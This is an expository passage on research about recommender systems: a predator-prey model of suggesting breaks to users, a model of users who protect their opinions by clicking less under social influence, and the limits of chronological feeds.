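Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, leave the recommendations alone and interrupt them. They borrow the equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. Use of the app is the predator, and the user's interest is the prey on which it feeds:

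change in λ = −αλ + βzλ(1 − p)

change in z = γz(1 − z) − δzλ(1 − p)

Here λ is how often the user returns to the app, z is her interest (between 0 and 1), and p is the fraction of visits on which the app suggests a break instead of an item. Good recommendations (β) raise use, which otherwise decays at rate α. Using the app depletes interest at rate δ, and interest recovers at rate γ.

Setting both changes to zero gives the long-run levels. With α = 0.2, β = 0.8 and γ = δ, a user who never gets a break settles at an interest of 0.25 and a visit rate of 0.75. If the app suggests a break on half of her visits, her interest settles at 0.5 and her visit rate at 1. She visits a third more often but consumes a third less, because she gets an item on only half of her visits.

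Whether this counts as a success depends on what the platform optimises. Saig and Rosenfeld maximise visits, and breaks help by that measure only if β is more than twice α. For a less absorbed user, the best schedule has no breaks. A platform that wanted people to consume as many items as possible would never suggest one. Breaks therefore serve users here only to the extent that tired users stop coming back, and the model has no term for a user's wish to spend more time on other things.

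Their learning algorithm predicts each user's response and sets a personal schedule. On simulated behaviour built from two real datasets, its schedules clearly outperformed myopic ones and often came close to the best possible schedule. Most major platforms already offer break reminders, but users have to set them up themselves. Sending such reminders through the recommender may backfire, as the bedtime campaign that Luo and colleagues analysed did when it increased night use.

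### Leaving it to the user

Users can also protect themselves by clicking less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, add a social network to their earlier model of opinions. A reactive user divides her chance of clicking by a fixed factor each time she notices that her opinion has moved too far from where it began. If the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from her own, she eventually stops clicking, and the feed no longer affects her directly.

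The recommender still affects her through her friends. The weights used earlier, 0.3 for the innate opinion and 0.2 for the current one, become 0.6 and 0.4 when she doesn't click. To include her friends, their average opinion replaces her own current opinion in the equation. If she starts at −1 and her friends, who click on everything, have settled at 0.25, she ends up at −0.5 without opening any articles. If she had clicked on everything too, she would have reached 0.25. Refusing to click prevents most of the drift, but she can't prevent the rest on her own.

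She also loses whatever she would have enjoyed reading. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh find that the strategy is worthwhile for people who care enough about keeping their opinions. This excludes anyone who hasn't noticed their opinions changing or has come to welcome the change.

Many platforms offer a blunter control, a chronological feed. The experiment on X suggests that switching to it changes how the platform ranks future posts but leaves the list of followed accounts as it was. To undo what the algorithm has already done, a user would also have to go through that list and remember which accounts she had chosen for herself.
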